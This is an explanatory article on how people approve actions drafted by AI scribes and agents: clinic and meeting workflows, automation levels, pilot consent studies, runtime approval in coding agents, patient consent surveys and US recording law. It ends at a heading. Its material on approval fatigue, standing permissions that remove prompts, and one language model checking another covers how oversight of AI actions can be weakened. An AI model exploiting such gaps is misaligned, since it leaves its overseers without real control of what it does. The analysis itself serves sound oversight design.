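# Human approval of AI-generated actions in workflows that start from recorded conversations

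## How a recorded conversation becomes an action

An AI scribe is software that records a conversation and drafts a written account of it. The best-studied ones are called "ambient" because they run in the background of a medical consultation, and they draft a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Others cover business meetings and telephone calls. Some of these tools now also prepare follow-up steps, such as a prescription order, a referral, a task for a colleague or an email. Each of these is an action, a step that changes something outside the drafting tool. Human approval means that a person accepts, changes or refuses the action before other people or systems start to rely on it.

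In an invented clinic visit, a woman with high blood pressure tells her family doctor that she has been tired for weeks. The doctor raises her daily dose of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, from 5 mg to 10 mg. He wonders aloud about a thyroid blood test, then drops the idea because another clinic ran one last month and found nothing wrong. The patient's husband says that she sometimes stops breathing in her sleep, and the doctor promises a referral to a sleep clinic. That evening, the patient gets a written message with the new dose and the plan. The actions to approve are therefore a prescription, a referral and a message, but not a blood test.

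### The five stages

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), an American evaluator's account of early adopters, describes four steps: conversation, transcript, clinical note and updated record. These are enough to describe a tool that only takes notes. When the software also prepares orders and letters, it helps to separate five stages: sound capture, transcript, summary, proposed action and execution.

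During capture, the doctor records the conversation as an audio file, often with a phone. At Stanford Health Care, the setting of *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, emergency physicians recorded through the health record system's own mobile app and chose at each visit whether to use it. Capture is the patient's best chance to step in, because much of what follows happens after she has gone home. According to KFF Health News, doctors commonly ask for spoken permission first, the patient can have the recording paused for something sensitive, and if she refuses to be recorded, the doctor will probably go back to typing.

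Speech recognition then converts the audio into text. This is harder than dictation because the software must also work out who is speaking, a task called speaker diarization. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in the English health service, lists diarization with microphones and voice detection as basic equipment. If the software attributes the husband's remark about her breathing to the patient, the history is wrong even though every word is correct. The doctor could catch this by reading the transcript, but it is far longer than any note he would have typed. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that Abridge, one of the larger vendors, links details in the note back to the transcript so that a doctor can look up the one sentence he doubts.

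At the third stage, a large language model (software that generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of text) turns the transcript into a note. Stanford's system filled four sections within minutes of the end of the recording: history, examination, results, and assessment and plan. Because a summary omits details by design, the draft may list the thyroid test under the plan, record that the doctor considered and rejected it, or leave it out. The next doctor can learn why nobody ordered the test only if the draft records the rejection. The clinician can step in at this stage, and their job is to "review, edit, and sign", according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a paper on the Cleveland Clinic's rollout. To find out where an error came in, a hospital has to keep each version of the text separately. Researchers at St Vincent's Hospital Melbourne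 did this for *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, collecting the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the clinician's corrected note from the record for each encounter.

Software can use the summary, and sometimes the patient's existing record, to prepare a proposed action, which is an order, letter, message or task that is ready to send but not yet sent. In March 2025 the Peterson Health Technology Institute listed laboratory and imaging orders, referral support, billing codes and requests for an insurer's prior authorisation among the potential uses of a scribe's output. Oracle was then aiming for an assistant that would propose lab tests and referrals, and Abridge was building support for medication and imaging orders. Several physicians in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* hoped that the scribe would also take on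 scheduling, refills and replies to patients' messages. An order form needs facts that nobody said aloud, such as the number of tablets and the name of the pharmacy, so the software has to get them elsewhere. The doctor can check all this, as can a nurse or assistant who handles the practice's outgoing orders.

During execution, the system carries out a proposal that someone accepted or that nobody stopped in time. It sends a prescription to the pharmacy, places the patient in the sleep clinic's queue, or sends a message to the patient's phone. People can still intervene afterward. The pharmacist may query the dose, or the patient may call because the message contradicts what she remembers. But by then they are correcting an action that has already happened, and someone may have made a wasted trip or spent a week on the wrong dose.

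An office meeting goes through the same stages. Four people at a furniture company meet about a late delivery to a hotel. One agrees to get a quote from a second supplier by Friday, and another agrees to rebook the van. Someone suggests offering the hotel a discount, but the sales manager says to hold off. They settle on a new delivery date. A meeting assistant records and transcribes the discussion, writes the minutes, and prepares two tasks and two emails, one to the supplier and one to the hotel. The discount corresponds to the thyroid test in the medical example. But nobody is clearly responsible for the minutes in the way a doctor is for a signed note, and each of the four may assume that one of the others has read the email to the hotel.

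### When a step takes effect

Suppose the draft note in the clinic lists the patient's old amlodipine dose, 5 mg, which the doctor said aloud. He can fix the mistake with a keystroke while the note is a draft. Once he signs it, the note joins the record that other people rely on. A colleague who sees the patient next month may read 5 mg, find her blood pressure still high, and prescribe 10 mg without realizing she already takes that dose.

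Signing the note does not change which tablets the patient gets, though, because the pharmacy works from a separate order. If the order goes out with 5 mg on it, the pharmacist dispenses the old dose, the patient takes it, and correcting the mistake requires a new prescription and at least one telephone call. The note and the order can also disagree, so a doctor who reads the note carefully and finds the right dose there still doesn't know which dose is in the order.

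The text's location on the screen is a poor guide to whether it is still a draft or has taken effect. At Stanford, the text appeared in the note's usual sections inside the record system before a physician had accepted it, but it was still a draft because nobody was supposed to act on it yet. At the furniture company, the email to the hotel takes effect when the hotel receives it, and the minutes take effect when the first colleague opens them and starts on her task, whether or not anyone has formally approved them.

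### How many people use these tools

Surveys from early 2026 suggest that somewhat under a third of American doctors use AI for documentation. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28 per cent of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21 per cent in 2024. The share using AI to draft replies to patients' portal messages, which is closer to an action, rose from 9 to 19 per cent. Doximity, a professional network, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members at about the same time, and 29 per cent said they used AI for voice-based documentation, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. The Association's category covers more than scribes and Doximity surveyed only its own members, so the close agreement between the two figures is partly luck.

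Counts of institutions are much higher. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Graetz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly two-thirds of hospitals using Epic, a widely used record system, had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. The Rollins School of Public Health, where the team works, gives the figure as 62 per cent of 2,784 hospitals, which includes hospitals still installing the software. PYMNTS reports that Abridge handles more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, and that the Cleveland Clinic used a scribe from another vendor, Ambience Healthcare, in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in its first year.

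Many doctors may seldom use an AI scribe even after their hospital has bought one. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) reports that one large academic health system gave more than 2,400 clinicians access on a single day in January 2025, and that by the end of March 20.1 per cent of visit notes included ambient scribing. In the UK, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues surveyed 598 general practitioners for *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (2026) and found that 40 per cent used scribes and a further 23 per cent had used one in the past. An August 2025 survey of 1,003 general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, had found 14 per cent using them. Use has probably grown, but the two surveys drew different samples, so the difference between their results is not a reliable measure of growth.

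### What they save

The most careful measurement comes from a randomised trial at UCLA Health in Los Angeles. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to three groups from 4 November 2024 to 3 January 2025. One group got Microsoft's DAX Copilot, one got Nabla, a competing product, and one carried on as before. The randomisation balanced the groups on how long physicians already spent on notes, how burnt out they were and how many days a week they held clinic. The main outcome was the change in time spent writing notes.

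Nabla users' writing time fell by 9.5 per cent relative to the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.8 to 17.2 per cent. DAX Copilot users' writing time fell by an estimated 1.7 per cent, but the interval ran from a 9.4 per cent fall to a 5.9 per cent rise, so the product may have saved no time. These results are weak evidence for ranking one product above the other. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports a direct comparison that favours Nabla by 7.8 per cent and only just reaches statistical significance. Both groups reported lower task load and less burnout, though Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm this. Both also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

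The effect is small when measured in seconds. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds for Nabla users, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It fell by 18 seconds for the control group, which had no scribe, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. The difference is 23 seconds, but without a control group, the full 41 seconds would have been attributed to the software.

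However, these averages may understate the scribes' effect on the notes they drafted, because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 per cent of their visits and DAX Copilot in 33.5 per cent. If the averages cover all of a physician's notes, and Nabla made no difference to the notes it did not draft, then an average difference of 23 seconds works out at nearly 80 seconds for each note it drafted.

Larger but less controlled studies suggest similar savings. Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe at five American academic centres with 6,772 who did not. Documentation time fell by 16 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, or 48 seconds a visit if there were twenty visits in those eight hours. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved about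 27 minutes, but clinicians at four of the five centres had opted in, and the most frequent users may differ from their colleagues in other ways. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes a second randomised trial, with 66 practitioners. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, a second-hand summary, puts that trial's saving at 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the pooled evidence for time savings as low-certainty, with a confidence interval that includes a loss of time.

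These time savings matter for approval because review uses up some of the time saved. The UCLA physicians read and corrected their drafts as part of writing their notes, so the 23 seconds saved presumably already account for whatever checking they chose to do. If a hospital asks for more careful checking, that will take some of those seconds, and at four words a second, 23 seconds is enough to reread about ninety words. Extra visits can also take up the saved time. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians with a scribe had about half a visit more per week, and their work outside scheduled hours did not fall significantly.

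### Three questions

Any workflow of this kind requires three decisions, made at different points and often by different people. First, the people in the room must decide whether the conversation may be recorded before anyone starts the recorder. Then someone who was there, or who has read the transcript, must check that the summary is right. Finally, someone must decide whether the action should happen, which an accurate summary doesn't settle. For example, a note may correctly record that the doctor promised a referral, but someone still has to decide whether to send it today, to which sleep clinic, and with how much of the patient's record attached.

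## What counts as a person's approval

A doctor clearly approves a referral to a sleep clinic if he reads the letter and presses a button under it. A vendor could also claim human approval if the doctor ignored a notification, ticked a box in the software's settings a month earlier, or said "yes" to the patient's husband while the recorder was running, but none of these clearly counts as approval.

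A person approves an action if they have the authority to decide on it, see that specific action, and accept it before it takes effect, while they can still refuse.

Who has the authority to approve an action depends on the action. A receptionist can approve a new appointment time but not a change of dose. If a doctor leaves a computer logged in, someone else could accept an order, and the log would show only that it was accepted from the doctor's account.

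Seeing the specific action means seeing what will be sent, such as the drug and dose on an order or the recipient and attachments of a letter. The line "Refer to sleep clinic" isn't enough if the letter has twenty years of medical records attached. Acceptance requires the person to act, so silence doesn't count. It also has to come before the action happens, because signing a referral that the clinic has already booked changes nothing. A person can refuse only if the screen offers a way to say no and saying no stops the action, so a screen with only "Accept" and "Remind me later" buttons doesn't allow refusal.

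Under this definition, a doctor who glances at an order for one second and accepts it has approved it, even if his attention has worn down by the fortieth request of the day, an effect researchers call approval fatigue. The law sometimes requires more. If the definition also required care, nobody could tell from the record whether an approval had taken place, because a log can show what was on the screen and for how long, but not what the doctor took in.

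### When the doctor does nothing

Suppose the doctor goes home ill before he has looked at the referral. If the workflow requires his approval, the letter isn't sent and the patient waits, possibly for weeks. If it gives him a veto window, the letter goes out at six o'clock because he has not stopped it. If it only gives him notice, the letter goes out and he receives a message about it. If it relies on later audit, the letter goes out and the practice manager may or may not check it in a sample at the end of the month. If he once gave standing permission for referrals, the letter goes out under that permission, which he gave before this patient's visit.

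Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out a scale for such differences, well known among engineers, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before acting. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if they ask, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

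Approval is therefore level 5, a veto window is level 6, and notice after the fact is level 7. If the doctor doesn't respond, the system sends the letter at level 6 but not at level 5. On a busy day the two levels may look the same to him, because he sees a list of pending letters either way.

Later audit and standing permission have no level of their own on the scale. An auditor can check actions from any level. Standing permission moves a whole class of actions from level 5 to level 7 or higher, but the scale has no level for the decision to move them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common mixture of standing permission and individual approval, called an "Approval Gate". Deny rules block some actions, allow rules let others through, and a person decides on the rest. Only the person's decisions are approvals in the sense used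 here, because the allow rules are standing permission.

The 2000 framework also separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees. AI Engineer's *workflow automation*, a short history of the subject, lists them as acquiring information, analysing it, choosing actions and implementing them. An AI scribe usually records and summarises with very little human help, then waits for a person's approval before it sends anything. So the doctor may approve a referral to one sleep clinic without learning that the software chose it from three, in which case he approved the referral but had no part in choosing the clinic.

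### Consent in the cockpit

Aviation researchers have studied this choice for decades under other names. Under "management by consent", the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Under "management by exception", it can start an action by itself, and the pilot steps in if something looks wrong. The first matches approval fairly well and the second matches the veto window fairly well, although some forms of management by exception give the pilot no fixed time to object.

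*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who expressed a strong preference for management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. They leaned towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not very critical. The automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of them at some point.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots give consent. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic control's instructions on matters such as route and altitude. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have caught before letting the automation proceed. They also varied the time pressure and the display design.

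*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), a conference paper on what appears to be the same experiment, explains the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot did not want, by doing less or more than he expects or by doing the task differently.

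The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review written at a US Air Force staff college, gives an example of how this happens. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, so the old restrictions would no longer apply. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to obey them. Pilots tend to check the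 instruments they expect to change, and they don't expect a runway change to delete their altitude restrictions, so they may not notice that the restrictions are gone.

The same review reports further results from the simulator study in Olson's dissertation, which was probably this experiment. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. When the system loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically, pilots were less likely to notice an impossible instruction to descend. The aircraft then climbed, and some pilots started troubleshooting the autopilot, which they presumed was faulty. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice the automation's inappropriate behaviour. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some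 of their initial training but did not yet have enough experience to make up for it.

Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports that pilots also detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. If the second finding holds up, telling people to be more suspicious of the software is not an adequate remedy.

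A clinic could easily have a version of the runway problem. Suppose that accepting the sleep-clinic referral also cancels the patient's next blood-pressure check, because the software's designers assumed that the specialist would take over her care. The referral on the screen is correct, and the doctor accepts it. He has approved only the referral, because he never saw the cancellation. The definition therefore requires the person to see the specific action and not just an accurate label for it, so if one click does two things, the person has to see both.

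The experiment's failure rates would be a poor guide to those in a clinic, because a pilot in descent has little time to answer, while a doctor can often leave a referral until the evening. Olson also cites research suggesting that automation helps pilots keep better track of the whole route by freeing them from the details of control. But the runway problem does not depend on time pressure, because a doctor who has all evening to read a referral letter still won't find a cancellation that isn't in it.

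None of this shows that management by exception works better. Olson and Sarter studied management by consent, and a pilot who misses a conflict when his consent is required is unlikely to catch it when it isn't. A person who manages exceptions also has to choose when to step in. He may overrule a machine that was about to get it right if he steps in early, but waiting leaves him less time to repair the damage. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods explored this choice in an experiment on future air traffic control and called it a dilemma.

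*Teammates Instead of Tools* compared the arrangements more directly, in an experiment where people identified targets with the help of drones. Participants performed better, and reported less stress and workload, when the automation worked by consent or by veto than when it gave them less help. Stress was slightly higher with a veto than with consent, and some participants disliked giving up the decision. One would "rather confirm first before the drone does". Performance in that experiment doesn't support choosing approval over a veto window, so the case for approval has to rest on what happens when nobody is looking at the screen.

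### Six design choices

The same choice now arises outside the cockpit with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, not just write about them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 pause at least some actions until a person decides whether to allow them. The paper calls this runtime approval and describes its design along six dimensions. Many of the systems are tools for programmers, but each dimension has a counterpart in the clinic.

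| Dimension | What the designer decides | Example from the survey | Counterpart in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval object | What the person accepts | Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the code it has written | The plan for the patient, then the orders that follow from it |
| Granularity | How much one decision covers | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks about each command by default | One order, or every order from a visit |
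| Trigger | When the system stops to ask | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks when an action would cross the boundary of its sandbox, a closed-off working area | Whenever something would leave the practice |
| Options | Which answers the person can give | LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject | Correcting the dose before accepting the order |
| Fatigue mitigation | How the system asks less often | Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, accepts one permission for a whole session | One permission for the morning's patients |
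| Information shown | What the person sees when deciding | Claude Code shows a file edit as a comparison of old and new text | The old dose beside the new one |

According to Wang and colleagues, some prompts ask little more than whether to allow an action, which leaves users "essentially guessing". Their examples are the default settings of the general-purpose agent Manus and ChatGPT's Actions feature. A person who answers yes to such a prompt has authority and could have refused, but hasn't approved the action because they haven't seen it. Showing the raw command is only a partial improvement, because many people can't read it. The clearest displays, such as comparisons of old and new text, tend to accompany file edits and whole plans, while everyday prompts often show a single line of code.

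The available answers affect how freely a person can refuse. With only "allow" and "deny", a doctor who spots a wrong pharmacy on an otherwise good order has to discard the order and start again, and on a busy afternoon he may approve it anyway. An edit button makes it easier to object, because he can correct the pharmacy and keep the rest of the order.

Most methods for reducing fatigue remove approvals. The most common is an "always allow" button, which gives standing permission for future actions of the same kind. Each click lets the agent do more without asking, and Wang and colleagues found only two systems with any way to narrow these permissions again. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent. This may be sensible, since an agent can do limited damage in a sandbox, but nobody approved the actions that no longer trigger prompts.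 Wang and colleagues also mention AutoPermissions, a research system that predicts users' decisions with 85.1 per cent accuracy. If an agent acted on such predictions, about one in seven would be wrong, and even a correct one would only be a good guess at the person's decision.

Wang and colleagues treat the popularity of runtime approval and similar controls as evidence that human participation is indispensable. This seems too strong. Fifteen of the 21 systems include runtime approval, which shows that companies consider it worth offering. But they could be offering it because customers expect it or because they worry about liability, as much as because it has stopped bad actions. Wang and colleagues also concede that it currently works poorly, and they describe its users as "OK-button machines".

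### Five hard cases

If software sends a draft message to a patient because the doctor hasn't responded within 24 hours, it does so without his acceptance. He may have read the message, liked it and left it to go, or he may have been on a plane, and the record looks the same in both cases. His agreement to the 24-hour rule when he installed the software doesn't count as approval of this message, because it was standing permission for messages in general, given before this one existed. If he had read the draft and pressed "send tomorrow", the same message would have gone out at the same time with his approval.

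When a person signs forty AI-generated notes with one click, whether he has approved them depends on what he did before the click. If he opened and read each note during the day and saved the signatures for the evening, he approved all forty. If he saw only a list of forty names, he approved none of them, because he was never shown the specific actions. A record of which notes he opened would help distinguish these cases, although it would not show that he had read them carefully. He may also be unable to refuse a single note. If the software won't let him remove a bad note from the batch, he can reject it only by rejecting the other thirty-nine.

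Approving actions in a batch is sometimes reasonable. Wang and colleagues describe IsolateGPT, a research system that groups related operations into a single decision while keeping each one visible. The new prescription and the message explaining it could reasonably be approved together, because the doctor has to compare them anyway. There is no similar reason to group forty notes about forty different patients, which share only the need for his signature.

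*Text regenerated after approval.* The doctor approves a message telling the patient to take one 10 mg tablet a day. The software then rewrites it in plainer English, and the version she receives says to take two of her tablets. This is right for the 5 mg tablets she has at home, but twice the intended dose for the 10 mg tablets she is about to collect. The doctor did not approve the rewritten message, so his approval again fails the condition that it cover the specific action.

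The simplest remedy is to cancel the approval whenever the software changes the text. Designers will want an exception for small changes, such as adding the date or the clinic's address, but it would be safer to show these details before the doctor accepts. Otherwise someone has to decide which changes are small, and in practice that will often be the software. It could count a change from "one tablet" to "two tablets" as small because very few letters differ, even though the dose doubles.

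Suppose the doctor set a rule last month to "always file follow-ups". He had the authority to do so, and he actively accepted the rule in good time. But he cannot have seen the specific action, because neither the patient's visit nor the referral existed yet. He may not even have had referrals in mind. He may have meant return appointments at his own practice, while the software applies "follow-ups" to anything that follows from a conversation.

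The rule may still be a good one. Clinics let nurses give flu vaccines under a standing order, and this works well without anyone claiming that a doctor approved each injection. The doctor is responsible for setting the rule and keeping it up to date. A log entry that reads "approved by doctor" hides the fact that the doctor approved only the rule, and makes it harder to discover later that the rule, not a hasty click, caused a mistake. "Filed under a rule of 7 September" would be more accurate.

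A spoken "yes" may not count as approval when it is picked up by the same microphone that produced the request. Suppose a doctor promises a patient a referral, and the software displays a prompt to send it. The microphone then picks up a "yes". The patient's husband, who has no authority to approve the referral, may have said it when the doctor asked whether he could drive her to the appointment. Or the doctor, who does have the authority, may have been answering a question from the patient without looking at the screen, in which case he did not approve the referral.

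Suppose instead that the doctor read the whole referral on the screen and said "yes" to it. That is an approval, because it meets every condition. But it is hard to prove, because the request and the evidence that he approved it both come from the same recording, interpreted by the same software. If the software attributes the husband's words to the doctor, it could create a promise that the doctor never made and then an approval to go with it. Wang and colleagues describe a similar circularity when one language model checks another, since an attack that works on the first may also work on the second. A tap on the screen takes the doctor about a second and does not depend on the recording.

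## Consent to being recorded

At the start of the visit, the doctor asks the woman with high blood pressure whether he may use an app that takes notes. "Go ahead," she says, and he starts the recorder. Her answer clearly lets him record the conversation. It may also let him send the audio to the company that makes the app, which transcribes it on its own servers. It is much less clear that the company may keep the recording afterwards and train its software on it. Her answer has little to do with whether the doctor may refer her to a sleep clinic, although the software will draft the referral from what she and her husband say.

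Recording a conversation, sending the recording, keeping it or training a model on it, and acting on it require four separate permissions. In practice, one spoken answer often has to cover all four. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what health care organisations had published about their methods and found that clinicians usually ask aloud at the visit, with written forms the second most common method. In their own material, vendors mostly left consent to the hospital.

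### Does agreeing to the recording cover the rest?

A hospital that wants to ask only once could argue as follows:

1. The patient agreed to the recording so that software could write the note.
2. The software can't write the note unless the vendor receives the audio, so she agreed to that too.
3. The vendor can't make good software unless it learns from recordings, so she agreed to the training.
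4. People write notes in order to act on them, so she agreed to the actions.

The first premise is true if the doctor told her what the recorder was for. The second is true of any app that sends audio to outside servers, but she can't agree to a step she doesn't know about. If she thought the doctor was using a dictaphone, her "go ahead" did not cover sending the audio to the vendor.

Many patients seem to accept a scribe but object to its vendor having their data. Lawrence and colleagues surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. Of these, 77 were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 61 did not want the vendor to have their data, so at least 35 people, about a third of the sample, held both views. Some of them might have dropped the objection once they understood that the scribe depends on the vendor having the data, and others might have refused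 the scribe. Patients can make that choice if the doctor names the company when asking for consent.

The third premise treats two uses of the audio as one. The vendor needs the audio briefly to write this patient's note, but it would train on the audio to write better notes for other people. Retention periods vary accordingly. UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*, a notice for patients, promises deletion after 30 days. One of the NYU physicians had heard from the product team that storage could last up to a year while the company studied transcripts to improve the technology, which "didn't make me comfortable". Fairness is a decent argument for allowing training, since today's patient benefits from software that learned from earlier patients. This argument may well persuade her to agree, but someone still has to ask her.

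The fourth premise fails because the patient agrees to a referral when she and the doctor discuss the referral. If she had refused the recorder, he could still have referred her, and having accepted the recorder, she can still turn down the sleep clinic. The NYU patients drew a similar line. While 63.1 per cent were comfortable with AI writing routine notes, only 42.7 per cent were comfortable with it supporting treatment plans, and 30.1 per cent with it supporting diagnosis. (These figures are about clinical reasoning and not about sending letters, so they are indirect evidence.)

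A patient's consent to being recorded covers the vendor's handling of the recording if the patient knows that a vendor is involved. It doesn't cover using the recording to train AI models or taking AI-generated actions based on it.

### How willingness changes with information

Lawrence and colleagues also tested whether giving patients more information about the scribe affected consent. Of the 103 patients, 84 (81.6 per cent) consented after a brief description. After a longer one that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3 per cent) consented, about a third fewer.

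This survey result is fragile. The patients were paid volunteers on a research app, most had finished college, and the survey mixed questions about their real visits with hypothetical scenarios. The longer wording also added several facts at once, so it is unclear which of them put people off, or whether the length alone did. But nearly all of these patients said they wanted such facts. 98.1 per cent rated who could access the recording as important or very important, and 96.1 per cent said the same of where the audio went.

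Refusals can be far rarer in real clinics. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, where fewer than 0.5 per cent of patients refused when the clinic put up signs or explained the tool aloud. In the New York survey, 18.4 per cent refused even with the brief wording. Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap, but survey participants don't have a doctor waiting for their answer. As one NYU internist put it, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Patients who only see a sign also aren't asked for an answer.

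A larger survey at Stanford suggests that some patients go along with a recording they would rather not have. For *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) received responses from 2,202 patients after visits in which the doctor had used a scribe. Clinicians had to notify everyone in the room beforehand, and patients could decline. Afterwards, 73.6 per cent wanted the doctor to use it again and 18.9 per cent did not. Some of those who did not may have changed their minds because of the recorded visit, but others probably had reservations from the start and did not say so. Most respondents were over 70, and the researchers did not know how many patients had ignored the survey, so the exact percentages may not apply to other clinics.

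*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, who had not necessarily encountered an AI scribe. Seventy-two per cent said a provider should tell them if AI takes notes during an appointment, and 56 per cent said the same about scheduling. More than half felt they had little or no say over AI in their care, and 63 per cent wanted more say. Forty-six per cent weren't sure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care.

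Patients differ on how often they want to be asked for consent. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed 55 patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Thirty-six wanted to give consent either each time the AI tool ran or at every visit, two options that are hard to tell apart. Six preferred to give it once for all future visits, and 12 wanted no AI. Thirteen said they would rather not hear about it. The survey is too small to show much more than that no single routine will suit every patient.

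A patient may also agree to be recorded and then withhold information. In New York, 35.0 per cent said they would censor themselves about mental health with a scribe running, 40.8 per cent about sexual health and 51.5 per cent about illegal activity. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) quotes a Kaiser social worker whose patients with HIV often don't even want the diagnosis in their chart. Kaiser told the reporters that its clinicians must obtain consent and that it records no one who hasn't given it. Even if that is true, a patient usually consents at the start of a visit, before she knows what will come up.

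### One party or all parties

Recording law in the United States varies by state. Under a one-party rule, any participant may record a conversation without telling the others. The federal Wiretap Act follows this rule, except when someone records in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as an invasion of privacy). Under an all-party rule, such as section 632 of California's Invasion of Privacy Act, everyone in a confidential conversation must agree to be recorded. Section 631 of the same act deals with outsiders who listen in.

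Under the Wiretap Act, the doctor in the invented clinic could record the couple with only his own consent. In California, he would need consent from both the wife and the husband. The doctor is also a party to the conversation, and his consent is easy to overlook when his employer chooses the software. CHCANYS's *Provider Consent to the Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026), a form from an association of New York health centres, asks clinicians to consent to a tool that records "the voice of anyone in the room".

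Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give notice and get consent before it collects voiceprints, which are measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker. The company must also publish a policy on how long it keeps them. A person might be willing to let software take the minutes of a meeting but not want it to recognise her voice at the next one. Software can label people "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" without knowing who they are, but it needs some kind of stored profile to identify them by voice from one meeting to the next.

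The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026), in force since 1 August, requires a healthcare professional to tell the patient aloud about the recording tool before recording anything for AI to transcribe. A poster in the waiting room is not enough. The Act does not require the patient's consent, although the bill as introduced, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026), required verbal consent and an opt-out. *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*, a briefing by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, advises providers to decide in advance how they will handle objections, since the Act contains no procedure for them.

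The table compares these rules. Its California and federal sums come from Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a filing against two hospital systems, and its Illinois sums come from a National Law Review article.

| Law | What it requires | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | One participant's consent, unless the purpose is a crime or tort | Up to $10,000 in damages |
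| California Invasion of Privacy Act | Everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation; no eavesdropping by outsiders | $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damage if that is more |
| California Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | The patient's authorisation before a provider discloses medical information, with some exceptions | $1,000 for a negligent release, without proof of harm, plus any actual damage |
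| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Notice, consent and a published retention policy for voiceprints | $1,000 per negligent violation, $5,000 per intentional one |
| Louisiana Act 649 | A spoken disclosure before recording | Discipline by the licensing board; no civil liability without gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

A doctor in California who fails to ask twenty patients for consent to record could expose his employer to claims of $100,000. In Louisiana, a doctor who fails to tell patients about the recording may face action by his licensing board, but the new Act shields him from their lawsuits unless he was grossly negligent or did so on purpose.

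None of these laws addresses the four questions separately. The recording laws come closest to addressing the question of training, but only indirectly, through the issue of who counts as an outsider.

### The Otter.ai ruling

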